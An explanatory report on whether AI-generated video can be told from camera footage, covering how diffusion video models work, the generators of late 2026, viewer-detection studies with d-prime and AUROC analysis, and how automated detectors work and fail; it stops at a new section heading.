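# AI-generated video and human-made video: whether they can still be told apart, and how platforms can verify who made what

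## What AI video can do now, and what there is to verify

AI-generated video is video whose pictures were produced by a trained model rather than recorded by a camera. The user either types a description (text-to-video) or supplies a picture for the model to animate (image-to-video), and the better models add speech and sound effects. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew wide attention to the technology in February 2024 with its Sora model. As of December 2026, several companies sell models whose short clips many viewers cannot tell from camera footage, and people post those clips in the same feeds as other posts.

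Platforms, newsrooms and courts therefore need a way to establish where a video file came from. How they can do that depends partly on how the video was made and partly on what exactly they want to verify.

### How a model turns noise into a clip

Most video models with published designs use diffusion, in which software starts from random noise and turns it into pictures in small steps.

It does this on a compressed version of the video. A five-second clip at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second holds about 332 million colour values, too many to handle directly. In one common design, a network called the encoder shrinks the clip eightfold in width and height and fourfold in time, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining point, or about 7 million in total. A matching decoder turns such numbers back into frames.

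Now write *x* for the compressed form of a real clip and *ε* for random noise of the same size. During training, the software picks a number *t* between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*

The main network takes *z*, *t* and a caption describing the clip, and estimates *ε* − *x*, the direction from the clip to the noise. The software then adjusts the network to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions of clips. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise (*t* = 1), runs the network to get the direction, and takes a small step the opposite way. It repeats this, typically a few dozen times, until *t* reaches 0. The decoder then produces the frames.

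The network processes all the frames together. It cuts the compressed clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a few frames, and relates every block to every other, so a face in the first second affects how that face looks in the fourth. Sora worked this way, and The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) called Sora the closest published comparison for Google's newer model. In the simplest design, the number of pairs of blocks grows with the square of the clip's length. A 30-second clip has about four times as many pairs as a 15-second one, which is one reason clips stayed short for so long.

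Text steers the process through the caption. At each step the software usually runs the network twice, once with the user's prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

*v* = *v*(without) + *w* · (*v*(with) − *v*(without))

A weight *w* above 1 makes the clip follow the prompt more closely. If it is too high, the colours become garish and the surfaces look glossy, which many people have learned to associate with AI. Reference pictures, video and sound can steer the network in much the same way, as inputs alongside the text.

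Image-to-video fixes the first frame in advance and has the network fill in the rest. If that frame is a real photograph, the model no longer has to invent the things it is most likely to get wrong. The face belongs to an actual person, the shop sign has real letters on it, and the light falls as it fell that day. A suspicious viewer who looks up the street will find that the street exists. The model adds only movement, and for the first second or two there may be very little of that to judge. (Errors tend to build up with distance from the supplied frame, so the end of such a clip is usually a better place to look than the beginning.)

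### The generators of late 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched its Seedance 2.5 model on 31 July 2026. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) describes a model that generates up to 30 seconds of picture and sound in one pass, twice its predecessor's limit, and lets users extend the result round by round to several minutes. One demonstration follows a singer in a single take from her dressing room, down a backstage corridor and out in front of a full arena. Users can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references, and can edit a finished video at a chosen timestamp. ByteDance worked on skin, eyes, lighting and colour saturation to remove the artificial look.

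On 5 November, Google announced its current model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which can generate and edit clips of up to 15 seconds, along with a 30% price cut (Nangia, 2026). According to TrustList's directory entry (2026), which draws on Google's own documentation, each further turn of the conversation can add 3 to 10 seconds, up to 30 in total. The same entry lists a price of about $0.07 per second at 720p, or about $1.04 for a full 15-second clip, and $0.209 per second at 4K, which Google produces by upscaling lower-resolution video. Developers pay these rates, but free users can try some of the new features in Google's Flow and Vids apps (Oberoi, 2026).

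Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, fully released Kling 4.0 on 15 October. It too makes 30 seconds of video in one pass, and extensions can bring a video to two minutes (杨, 2026, *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*). Users can set up to ten keyframes, which are images the video must pass through. Kuaishou says the model also offers stereo sound, closer lip movements, and speech in many languages and accents, including Cantonese and Indian English (reprinted in 杨, 2026, *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成*). Before version 4.0, Kling subscriptions cost $10 to about $180 a month, according to Sacra, an investor research firm.

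Short length and low resolution are now poor clues that a video is AI-generated. Thirty seconds is a routine setting, and even the shorter limits can be business decisions. The Next Web described the 10-second cap on Google's first Omni model as a deployment choice rather than a technical limit. Kling AI (2026) has offered video generated directly at 4K since April.

Price matters as much as quality to anyone who has to check uploads. The Chinese model Vidu Q4 Preview starts at 0.09 yuan a second, a little over one US cent, according to DoNews' November 2026 comparative test, *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. At such prices a person can make hundreds of variants of a clip and post only the one that works.

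All of these are services. The company runs the model, so it can refuse a request, keep a log, or mark the output. Open-weight models remove that control because their makers publish the trained network for anyone to download. Alibaba released Wan 2.2 this way in July 2025. Its small version makes five seconds of silent 720p video in under nine minutes on a single consumer graphics card, which is well below what the paid services of late 2026 offer. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete any step that marks the output, train the model further on one person's face, and keep using it after its maker stops supporting it.

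OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with synchronized dialogue and sound effects, in September 2025, together with an app for sharing clips. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store, but downloads had dropped 45% by January. In March 2026 the company announced that it was ending the whole product, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*; it was short of computing power, and Sora used a lot. A deal for Disney to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion fell through at the same time. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

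Sora may come back in another form. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* broke the story in October. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), which relayed that report, OpenAI was in talks with a start-up founded by the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and Sujay Jaswa, formerly of Dropbox. The start-up would adapt Sora into a tool for professional filmmakers and give OpenAI shares. Neither side had commented publicly, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) still carried a notice that the product was gone.

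Sora's closure could complicate verification. Its clips are still circulating, but OpenAI has said it will permanently delete the data associated with people's use of the product. Any method that relies on asking a company whether its system produced a video works only as long as the company keeps the means to check.

### What still goes wrong

The DoNews test ran Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 on the same prompts, including several chosen because video models have failed at them for years. When prompted to show someone eating spaghetti, most of the models still could not show a fork winding loose noodles into a bundle. In Vidu's clip, the noodles lay flat on the plate, then were suddenly curled once the fork went up. In a fight scene, Vidu gave a flying pair of glasses an extra arm, and in Kling's clip, clear lenses broke into black shards. Vidu also turned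 the lettering on an illuminated sign into gibberish.

Objects changed too. Given reference pictures for a quarrel at a watermelon stall, Kling changed the colour of the scales' base and the number on the display, while Seedance lost a scooter. Kling did well with a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging steel balls, and Seedance's version was a bit slow. In Vidu's version, the balls merged and then flew about after five seconds, and in Wan's they were wrong from the start. The tester also reports a more general complaint from people who make videos for a living, that a character's face drifts from one shot to the next.

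Other testers saw progress on these points. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, used Kling 4.0 to generate a street chase from two reference pictures and noticed that a cardboard box buckled when the running man fell against it, but still called randomness a permanent feature of AI video. For longer pieces, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, published in September 2026, identified identity drift and cascading failures as the main problems in existing production pipelines and proposed a system of several cooperating AI agents to overcome them.

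These failures should probably give viewers little comfort. The testers picked hard scenes and reported what went wrong, while someone who wants to deceive would pick an easy one, such as a single shot of a person talking to a camera, generate it twenty times and post the best result. Twenty 15-second attempts with Google's model at 720p cost about $21. A visible failure is good evidence that a clip is generated, but the absence of failures is very weak evidence that it isn't.

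### Four questions that people run together

"Is this video real?" can mean at least four things. Did a model generate the pictures? Has anyone altered the recording? Who is responsible for the video? And is what it shows true?

A reporter can film an interview with a mayor in a cluttered office, then have an AI tool replace the office with a view of the city. This is now an ordinary feature. Kling 4.0 can add, change or delete subjects and backgrounds in existing footage. According to Dataconomy, Google's first Omni model lets users shoot a video, then change the actions in it, add characters or move it to another setting.

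A model generated the background, but whether it also generated the mayor depends on how the software worked. If the software cut her out and pasted her over a new backdrop, her pixels still come from the camera. If an editing model passed the whole frame through its encoder and decoder, it redrew her face too, however faithfully, and a strict test for generated pixels could flag every part of the image. Either way, someone altered the recording. The reporter and the station that broadcast the interview are responsible for it, as they would be if they had used no AI. The video is true as a record of the mayor's statement, because she said those words. But if the new background were a flooded street, the video would give viewers the false impression that she had gone to the disaster area, with almost no change in the amount of AI used.

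Knowing whether a video was generated also doesn't settle whether it misleads people. Unaltered phone footage of a 2019 flood deceives viewers if it is posted as this morning's. A generated reconstruction of a plane crash that follows the flight recorder may be accurate in every important respect. A tool that detected generated video perfectly would flag the reconstruction and pass the flood footage.

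"Human-made" doesn't mark a clean boundary either. Phones sharpen and brighten pictures with trained models, and editors remove a microphone from a shot or redo the lips for a dubbed version. Someone may spend a week writing a prompt of several pages, drawing ten keyframes and cutting the results together, without producing any camera footage. A doorbell camera records real video with no human taking part. 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes general-purpose AI agents that make a promotional film by writing code. The agent finds the material, animates it and adds a voice, in one example for about $2. Because a program draws the pictures and no video model need be involved, the result may not count as AI-generated video under the definition at the start of this section, though few viewers would call it human-made.

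A platform therefore has to decide which of the questions its label answers, and how much alteration is enough to trigger it.

### Two meanings of "indistinguishable", and how to measure error

Generated clips are *perceptually indistinguishable* from real ones when viewers call them fake no more often than they call real clips fake. The comparison with real clips is essential because viewers who label 60% of generated clips as fake may also label 60% of real clips as fake, in which case they are suspicious of video in general but can't tell which clips are generated.

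*Statistically indistinguishable* is a far stronger condition: no test of any kind, by a person or by software, separates generated from real clips better than guessing. It has an exact form. Let *P* be the distribution of real clips and *Q* that of generated ones. The *hit rate* of a test is the share of generated videos that it correctly flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of real videos that it wrongly flags. The largest gap that any test can achieve between these two rates equals the total variation distance between the distributions,

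TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ ∫ |*p* − *q*|

and statistical indistinguishability means that this distance is zero. If it were 0.04, the best conceivable test, faced with an even mix of real and generated clips, would be right 52% of the time.

Clips can pass the first standard and fail the second badly. For example, Google's Omni models put a watermark in every video that viewers cannot see but specialized software can read. Even without a watermark, a generator may leave regularities in the pixels that people cannot see. No experiment can prove that clips are statistically indistinguishable, because it would have to rule out every possible test, including those nobody has written yet. A single working detector, however, disproves it for the clips in question. When a platform re-encodes all uploads with the same software, the distance between the two distributions can only shrink or stay the same.

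(The choice of real clips matters as well. If every generated clip in a test set lasts exactly 15 seconds and the real ones don't, software can score brilliantly by reading the clock.)

Detectors usually output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a video is flagged. If three generated clips score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the generated clips and wrongly flags one real one. At 0.35, it catches all three generated clips and still wrongly flags one real one. At 0.65, it flags no real clips but catches only two of the generated ones.

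*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen generated clip scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. The generated clip scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs here. In the other pair, it scores 0.4 and the real clip scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 89%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

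A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless to a platform, because most of the video that platforms handle is real. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 uploads are generated, and that a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 180 of the generated videos and 490 of the 9,800 real ones, so nearly three in four of its flags are wrong. If half the uploads were generated, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. A published accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of generated videos in the test.

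### The evidence a platform can use

For any uploaded file, a platform has some or all of the following to go on:

- **Viewers' eyes:** what users, moderators or experts notice in the picture and sound.
- **A detector:** software that infers from the picture or sound alone whether a model generated it.
- **A signed record:** Content Credentials, a tamper-evident history of what made the file and what changed it.
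- **A hidden watermark:** a signal that the generator put into the picture or sound, for a matching reader to find.
- **Vouching at the source:** cameras that sign footage as they record it, and accounts tied to a verified person or organisation.
- **The uploader's declaration:** a box ticked, truthfully or otherwise, at the moment of posting.

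## Judging by eye: how well viewers tell generated video from real

Researchers test whether people can spot AI-generated video by mixing real and generated clips and asking viewers which is which. In most experiments since late 2025, viewers have been right between 57% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A few groups did much better, and on clips from one model viewers did no better than chance. Much of the variation in results comes from how the researchers chose their clips and scored the answers.

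### Runway's test of its own model

Runway ran the experiment with the most participants, testing a model it sells. In January 2026, *The Turing Reel* reported that 1,043 people had each judged 20 five-second clips, half of them generated by Runway's Gen-4.5 model, and had got 57.1% right. To make the generated clips, Runway gave the model the first frame of stock videos showing faces, people in motion, animals, nature and cities, and had it generate the rest. Runway generated each clip once and did not retouch it, so viewers saw ordinary output rather than the best of many attempts.

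Runway concluded that over 90% of people could not reliably tell the difference. It counted people as able to tell if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, which 99 people (9.5%) did. A guesser reaches 15 only 2.1% of the time, so if everyone had guessed, about 22 people would have passed. But suppose that everyone had the same slight ability and was right with probability 0.571 on each clip. The share who would pass is then

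P(15 or more) = Σ C(20, *k*) · 0.571^*k* · 0.429^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 15 to 20, ≈ 8.0%

or about 83 people. The 99 who passed are therefore only slightly more than luck would pick out of a crowd in which nobody had any special talent.

A score below 15 also doesn't show that someone can't tell generated video from real. A viewer who was right 70% of the time in the long run would still score below 15 in 58% of such tests. The average is more useful, and it means that people were slightly better than chance at recognising this model's five-second clips.

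### People speaking to a camera

Runway's viewers correctly identified real clips (58.0%) about as often as generated ones (56.1%). When those two figures differ, a single overall percentage can be very misleading. In September, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) reported in *DF26* that people caught 52.6% of generated clips, which they described as near chance.

Their dataset, also called DF26, has 271 real clips of one person speaking (to a webcam, at a podium or in a studio) and 2,420 generated ones. For each real clip, an AI model wrote a description from four of its frames, and seven video models generated clips from that description. Three of the seven, all open-weight, also generated clips from the real clip's first frame. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, labelled muted five-second clips over 232 sessions. They could replay each clip up to ten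 times.

These viewers were not guessing, because they called only 24.0% of the real clips fake. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of their success rates on the two kinds of clip, was (52.6 + 76.0) / 2 = 64.3%. (The paper's breakdown by model adds up to 588 correct answers out of 1,151, or 51.1% rather than 52.6%, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

Psychologists have a standard way to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Suppose that each clip arouses some amount of suspicion in the viewer. For real clips the amounts follow a bell curve, for generated clips they follow the same curve shifted upwards, and the viewer says "fake" whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

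*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it. For DF26, *z*(0.526) is 0.07 and *z*(0.240) is −0.71, so *d′* is about 0.77. A *d′* of zero means viewers cannot tell the clips apart. People who become more suspicious of all clips, perhaps because they have seen a lot of AI video, will catch more generated clips and mistake more real ones for generated, but their *d′* stays the same.

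A viewer with a *d′* of 0.77 and no bias toward answering "real" or "generated" would judge about 65% of single clips correctly. Shown one real and one generated clip side by side, the same viewer would pick out the generated one about 71% of the time. A detector of equal skill would have an AUROC of about 0.71.

Viewers do have some real ability, but a platform could not rely on it. In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads, 200 of them generated, viewers who performed like the DF26 students would flag 105 of the generated videos and 2,352 real ones, so only about one flag in 23 would be right. People would presumably flag fewer clips in a feed than in an experiment where half the clips are generated, but they would then miss more of the generated ones.

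Detection rates also varied widely between models. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75.2% of those from Alibaba's Wan 2.6. They caught only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3, an open-weight model from the software company Lightricks, had continued from a real first frame. Shykula and colleagues point out that viewers called real clips fake almost as often (24.0%), which makes the LTX clips perceptually indistinguishable from real ones (*d′* = 0.04). This result is based on 107 answers, so the true hit rate could plausibly be between about 18% and 34%. Several software detectors did better than viewers on the same clips, reaching an AUROC of around 80%.

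More popular models were not always more convincing. Of the seven models, Grok Imagine 1.0 scored highest on a public leaderboard of viewer preferences, but viewers recognised its videos as generated more often than any other model's. Perhaps some qualities people like in a video, such as rich colour or dramatic light, also make them suspect it is generated.

The same students judged clips from two older kinds of fake, in which software swaps a face or re-animates a mouth. They caught 74.5% of the fakes in one collection and 69.8% in the other, and recognised the real clips about as well as they did in DF26. Fully generated scenes are thus harder to spot than the deepfakes studied in much of the earlier research.

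### Crisis footage

Talking heads are easy for video models to generate. Floods, explosions and crowds ought to be harder, and a convincing fake of one could do more damage. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) introduced RA-Bench, a dataset built on 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other major public events. Nine models each received the first frame of a real clip and a written description, and generated a continuation. This imitates a plausible deception in which someone takes a news photograph and fabricates the rest of the scene.

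The researchers trained twenty students on the task, then had them label the silent clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated". Across 53,550 judgments, the students labelled 60.3% of the generated clips and 22.8% of the real ones "generated". Detection rates again differed widely between models. The students caught 75.8% of clips from OmniWeaving, an open model, but only 45.1% of those from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, the predecessor of ByteDance's current model. With a false alarm rate of 22.8%, the Seedance figure gives a *d′* of about 0.51, which means the students could still tell Seedance clips from real ones to some extent.

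The reviewers may have had more help than an ordinary viewer would. The real clips ran 3 to 15 seconds, about 10 on average, while no generated clip was longer than 8. A reviewer who noticed this could safely call any clip over 8 seconds real. Each reviewer also got a lot of practice, judging nearly 2,700 clips, about nine in ten of them generated. On the other hand, long sessions are tiring, and the instructions did not set a minimum viewing time.

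RA-Bench also provides a rough check on Runway's own test of Gen-4.5. Its reviewers caught 59.7% of clips from a Runway model, close to the 56.1% that Runway reported, but they mislabeled far fewer real clips as generated (22.8% against 42.0%). Their *d′* was therefore 0.99, against 0.36 in Runway's test. Runway's result was unusually favorable to the generator, but the gap does not show that its test was unfair, because training, the length clue and the choice of footage could all have contributed.

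### Why the results differ

Several of the experiments seem to contradict one another. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature, each 8 to 12 seconds long, to 87 people with no professional experience in AI, graphics or video. The viewers were right 60% of the time. They recognized as generated only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from text, but 79% of those that LTX Video had animated from a still picture.

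| Experiment | Generated clips | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Gen-4.5, from a real first frame | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| Shykula and colleagues | All seven models | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Shykula and colleagues | LTX 2.3, from a real first frame | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.04 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 76.5% | 24.0% | 1.43 |
| Liang and colleagues | All nine models, from a real first frame | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |
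| Liang and colleagues | Seedance 2.0, from a real first frame | 40.7% | 22.8% | 0.51 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, from text | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | LTX Video, from a picture | 79% | 36% | 1.16 |

(The *d′* values here come from the pooled rates, so they are approximate.)

With many models, a real first frame probably makes a generated clip harder to spot. For DF26, Shykula and colleagues ran the same models with text alone and with a real first frame. With the frame, the hit rate fell from 45.4% to 25.2% for LTX 2.3 and from 52.1% to 33.6% for Wan 2.2, but barely changed for Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, from 42.7% to 46.0%. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz and colleagues found that clips made from a starting picture were easier to spot than clips made from text. But they used a different model for each method and only six clips per method, so the result may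 reflect the difference between Veo 3 and LTX Video as much as the difference between text and pictures.

Accuracy also depends on what the clip shows. Runway's viewers were right 58% to 65% of the time on faces, hands and human action, but only 45% to 47% on animals and architecture. Scores below 50% mean people tended to take the generated clips for the real ones. Human movement may give fakes away. In *Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the eyes of 36 observers, errors in the movement of living things drew more attention than flaws in texture. DF26 fits this explanation too, because a person seated in front of a microphone moves little.

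Generated video can also get physics wrong. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 people on five-second clips without identifiable people, generated by Veo 3.1. Participants were right 66.4% of the time on average, and 36 of the 40 scored above 50%. They did better on physics demonstrations, such as a lit match going into a glass of water (70.8%), than on professional stock footage of nature, wildlife, food and sport (62.0%).

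Viewers sometimes mistake real footage for generated video. In the *Synthetic Realities* test, they correctly identified only about 48% of the real nature clips. The averages reported by Sarfraz and colleagues don't support their claim of a general bias towards assuming that a clip is synthetic. Viewers answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time, although half the clips were AI-generated, so the suspicion seems to have been specific to scenery.

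Viewers did best on videos of hands cutting, crushing and squeezing things. These belong to a genre called ASMR, which uses close-up sounds and textures to give the viewer a pleasant tingling feeling. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people were right 87.5% of the time on average, and 81.25% of the time against Veo 3.1 Fast, the hardest of the four models to detect. Such scenes expose models' mistakes. In one Sora 2 clip from the collection, a tomato kept its shape after the knife had sliced it, and in another the knife cut into the hand.

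The 87.5% figure needs some care, however. The researchers played sound whenever a clip had any, and Wan 2.2, one of the four models, makes silent video. If the real clips kept their sound, viewers could have identified Wan 2.2's clips by their silence alone. The group of viewers was also small and included researchers who work on video generation. The paper's results are also inconsistent. It describes an equal mix of real and generated clips, and with that mix, 87.5% accuracy would require an F1 score (a combined measure of the share of fakes people catch and the share of their "fake" verdicts that are right) of at least about 86%, but the paper reports 70%. If most of the clips were real, 87.5% is less impressive, because viewers could score well by calling most clips real.

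Sound may not help viewers much. In Klein and colleagues' experiment, observers compared two clips at a time, under conditions that varied how picture and sound fitted together. They identified the synthetic content reliably, doing best when they had visual clues and worst when they had only the sound. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, as the *d′* calculation above shows, so their success is consistent with fairly modest scores elsewhere.

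The University of Florida (2026) reported that people in deepfake tests correctly told real videos from fake ones about two-thirds of the time, in line with most of these averages.

How researchers choose the clips can matter more than any of this. Runway used the first take, while the designers who made the clips for *Synthetic Realities* generated several candidates and kept the best one. Liang and colleagues had viewers choose. From 16,038 generated clips, they kept the 1,080 that all three assigned reviewers had called real, then showed those to two new reviewers. Both new reviewers called 633 of them (58.6%) real. If the two had judged genuine footage independently and called it real as often as the first group did, both would have called about 52% of it real. The comparison is rough because it involves only two people, but it suggests that a fairly simple filter can select, from a generally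 unconvincing set of fakes, clips that viewers accept as readily as camera footage.

It also limits what a platform can gain by asking more people. Averaging many opinions evens out differences between viewers, which can be large. One RA-Bench reviewer caught 18.8% of the generated clips and another caught 87.5%, largely because they differed in how readily they called anything generated. But averaging would not correct the verdicts on those 633 clips, because all five people who judged each one were wrong.

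### Confidence and sharing

People who can't reliably spot generated video might still do little harm if they knew this and held back from sharing clips. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study of how well people judge their own ability. A year earlier, the researchers had shown 973 American adults 18 silent clips each. The clips showed everyday scenes about health, the environment and entertainment, and half were generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants said whether each clip was AI-generated or human-made, how certain they were, and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends.

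The viewers were right 62.5% of the time, with an average *d′* of 0.66. As a group, they had predicted their accuracy closely before starting (61.9%), but on average they overestimated how they ranked compared with others by about 13 percentile points.

The overall prediction was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overrate themselves the most, but luck probably explains a good part of the pattern. With 18 clips per person, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 13.7. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore unlucky, and their expectation of 59% may not have been far off their long-run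 ability. People probably do differ in skill, but once chance is accounted for, the standard deviation is nearer 8 points than 14.

Xue and colleagues measured each person's excess certainty, meaning their average stated confidence minus the share of clips they got right. People whose excess certainty was one standard deviation higher (about 20 points) were more willing to share, by 0.33 on a seven-point scale. Average willingness was only 2.44, so the difference is noticeable but not large. Once the researchers accounted for excess certainty, neither people's predicted scores nor their rankings of themselves against others were significantly linked to sharing.

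Overconfidence was associated with more sharing when participants thought a clip was human-made, and with less when they thought it was AI-generated. This makes sense if people value footage they believe is real and are more willing to act on that belief when they feel sure. But the study can't show that overconfidence causes sharing, because participants answered all three questions about a clip together, and being asked where a video came from may itself affect whether someone wants to share it.

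Participants who used AI tools more, or rated their own AI literacy higher, were better at spotting generated clips but also overestimated their ability more than others did. Older participants were also more overconfident, because they did worse without lowering their expectations to match. Training people to look for errors could therefore make some of them better at spotting fakes but leave them overconfident.

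### Conditions that the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tested Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 or Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. The most recent model in DF26 dates from March 2026, and the participants in *Sure Enough to Share?* saw clips from 2025 models. Hit rates vary so much from one model to the next that a figure for Kling 3.0 may not hold for Kling 4.0.

Long videos are another gap in the evidence, since most of the generated clips lasted between 2 and 12 seconds, far less than current models can produce. People may well do better on long videos, because the model has more chances to make a mistake and the viewer has more chances to notice one. That advantage would disappear if the maker cut the video into short shots, as film editors already do.

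The results also give little evidence of how well viewers spot fakes of people they know. Someone might spot a fake of their sister from the way she holds her head, even if strangers would accept it. DF26 includes politicians and other public figures, but the researchers broke down the results by model, not by whether the viewer recognised the speaker. They also left the four commercial models out of the "official statement" category because of restrictions on the platform they used, so there is no figure for the best-known generators on the kind of clip that worries people most in an election.

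In all of these experiments, viewers had to judge the clip on its own. In ordinary life, they can also see which account posted a video, read the comments, and look for other footage of the same event. This context could help a great deal, especially with a public event that many people filmed. It could also mislead them if a trusted friend has shared the clip or the caption gives a real place and date.

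The viewers in studies that measured hit rates all knew that some clips might be fake and were looking for signs of it. The eye-tracking study by Shi and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. Its participants first watched 20 clips normally, so that they could describe what happened, and only then judged whether another 20 were generated. In one generated clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while the apparatus holding the stick changes and one stick becomes two. People who were simply watching looked at the balloon, while those checking for AI spent more time looking at the apparatus.

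## Running a detector on the video itself

A detector analyzes only the picture or sound, so it doesn't require cooperation from the generator's maker. In principle, it works on clips from open-weight models and discontinued services as well as current ones. It can also pick up traces that no viewer would notice. But these traces differ between generators, and ordinary re-encoding removes some of them. In tests from the second half of 2026, detectors with excellent published scores often did little better than guessing on clips from newer models or clips that had passed through several apps.

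### What detectors look for

Some detectors separate a picture's fine patterns, such as the grain of a wall, from its coarse ones, such as the gradient of a sky, and measure the fine ones. A generator builds a full-size picture from a much smaller set of numbers, and the enlargement leaves irregularities in the fine patterns. These irregularities are attractive as evidence because different generators often leave similar ones. But platforms compress fine patterns the most, as Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Perception Gap*, a test of 18 detectors.

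The decoder can also leave a trace over time. Many video models keep one set of numbers for every four frames, so the decoder produces the first frame alone and the rest in groups of four, and quality varies slightly with a frame's position in its group. *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation without access to the generator. The software passes 13 frames of the suspect clip through a freely available encoder and decoder and records the error in each reproduced frame. It repeats this from 24 starting points, each one frame later than the last. Some frames are hard to reproduce wherever the software starts, so it subtracts each frame's average error. If a four-frame decoder made the clip, the remaining error dips at every fourth start, when the software's groups line up with the original ones. Camera footage has no such groups, so its error shouldn't show this pattern.

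In videos from 30 of the 36 generator versions that Sun and colleagues could compare, the cycle was significantly stronger than in real footage. But it is modest evidence about any single clip. For the median version, a threshold that flagged 5% of real clips caught 34% of generated ones. A strong cycle also shows only that a decoder produced the pixels, which could be true even of the mayor's face in the real interview with an altered background.

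Other detectors compare neighbouring frames. D3, one of the 18 that Liu and colleagues tested, measures how the change between frames itself changes, much as acceleration describes a change in speed. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) estimates how the contents of one frame move, shifts them accordingly, and measures how much the result differs from the next frame.

Many detectors use a small classifier trained on top of a large vision model that has already learned to represent pictures in general, instead of relying on hand-picked clues. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text, can also describe a physical error that a person can check, such as a knife passing through a hand. This makes them appealing to moderators, but the explanation may not be what produced the verdict, as happened with one of these models.

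### Training, scoring and choosing a threshold

Researchers train a detector by showing it labelled clips and adjusting it until it scores generated ones higher than real ones. Given a new video, the detector typically scores a sample of frames and averages those scores into one for the whole video.

The choice of training clips matters because a detector will use any difference between the AI-generated and human-made ones. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a collection, AIGVDBench, from 31 generators and re-encoded every clip in H.264 so that a detector couldn't score well by recognising the file format.

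Liang and colleagues found that Skyra, a vision-language detector, relied on a clue of this kind. Skyra receives 16 frames, each with its timestamp written beside it. When the researchers generated clips of about five seconds instead of varying the length, the hit rate of one version rose from 33.8% to 96.4%. When they replaced the timestamps with frame numbers but left the pictures unchanged, its balanced accuracy across nine generators fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. In a dataset released with Skyra, a final timestamp of exactly five seconds correlated with whether a clip was labelled real or generated, so the detector had probably learned to use the timestamps to classify videos.

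A finished detector still needs a threshold. The sensible way to choose one is to run the detector on real videos like those it will be used on, and pick the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed. The thresholds that come with published detectors can work very badly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one detector flagged every video and another caught 0.4% of the fakes. Among the general-purpose chat models that Liang and colleagues tried, GPT-5.5 labeled only 2.9% to 4.4% of generated clips as generated. When they asked it for a numerical rating instead, its AUROC was 62.1%, so it had some ability to rank the clips, but its yes-or-no answers lost most of that information.

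AUROC can mislead in the other direction, by making a detector look more useful than it is. In *Reality Perception Gap*, D3 had the highest AUROC, at 69.3%, but with a threshold set for 1% false alarms it caught 1.3% of the fakes, about what random flagging would catch. WaveRep, a texture-based detector with a lower AUROC of 63.8%, caught 14.1%, and none of the other 16 detectors caught more. For a platform that handles mostly real video, the share of fakes caught at a low false-alarm rate is more useful than AUROC.

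### Generators the detector has not seen

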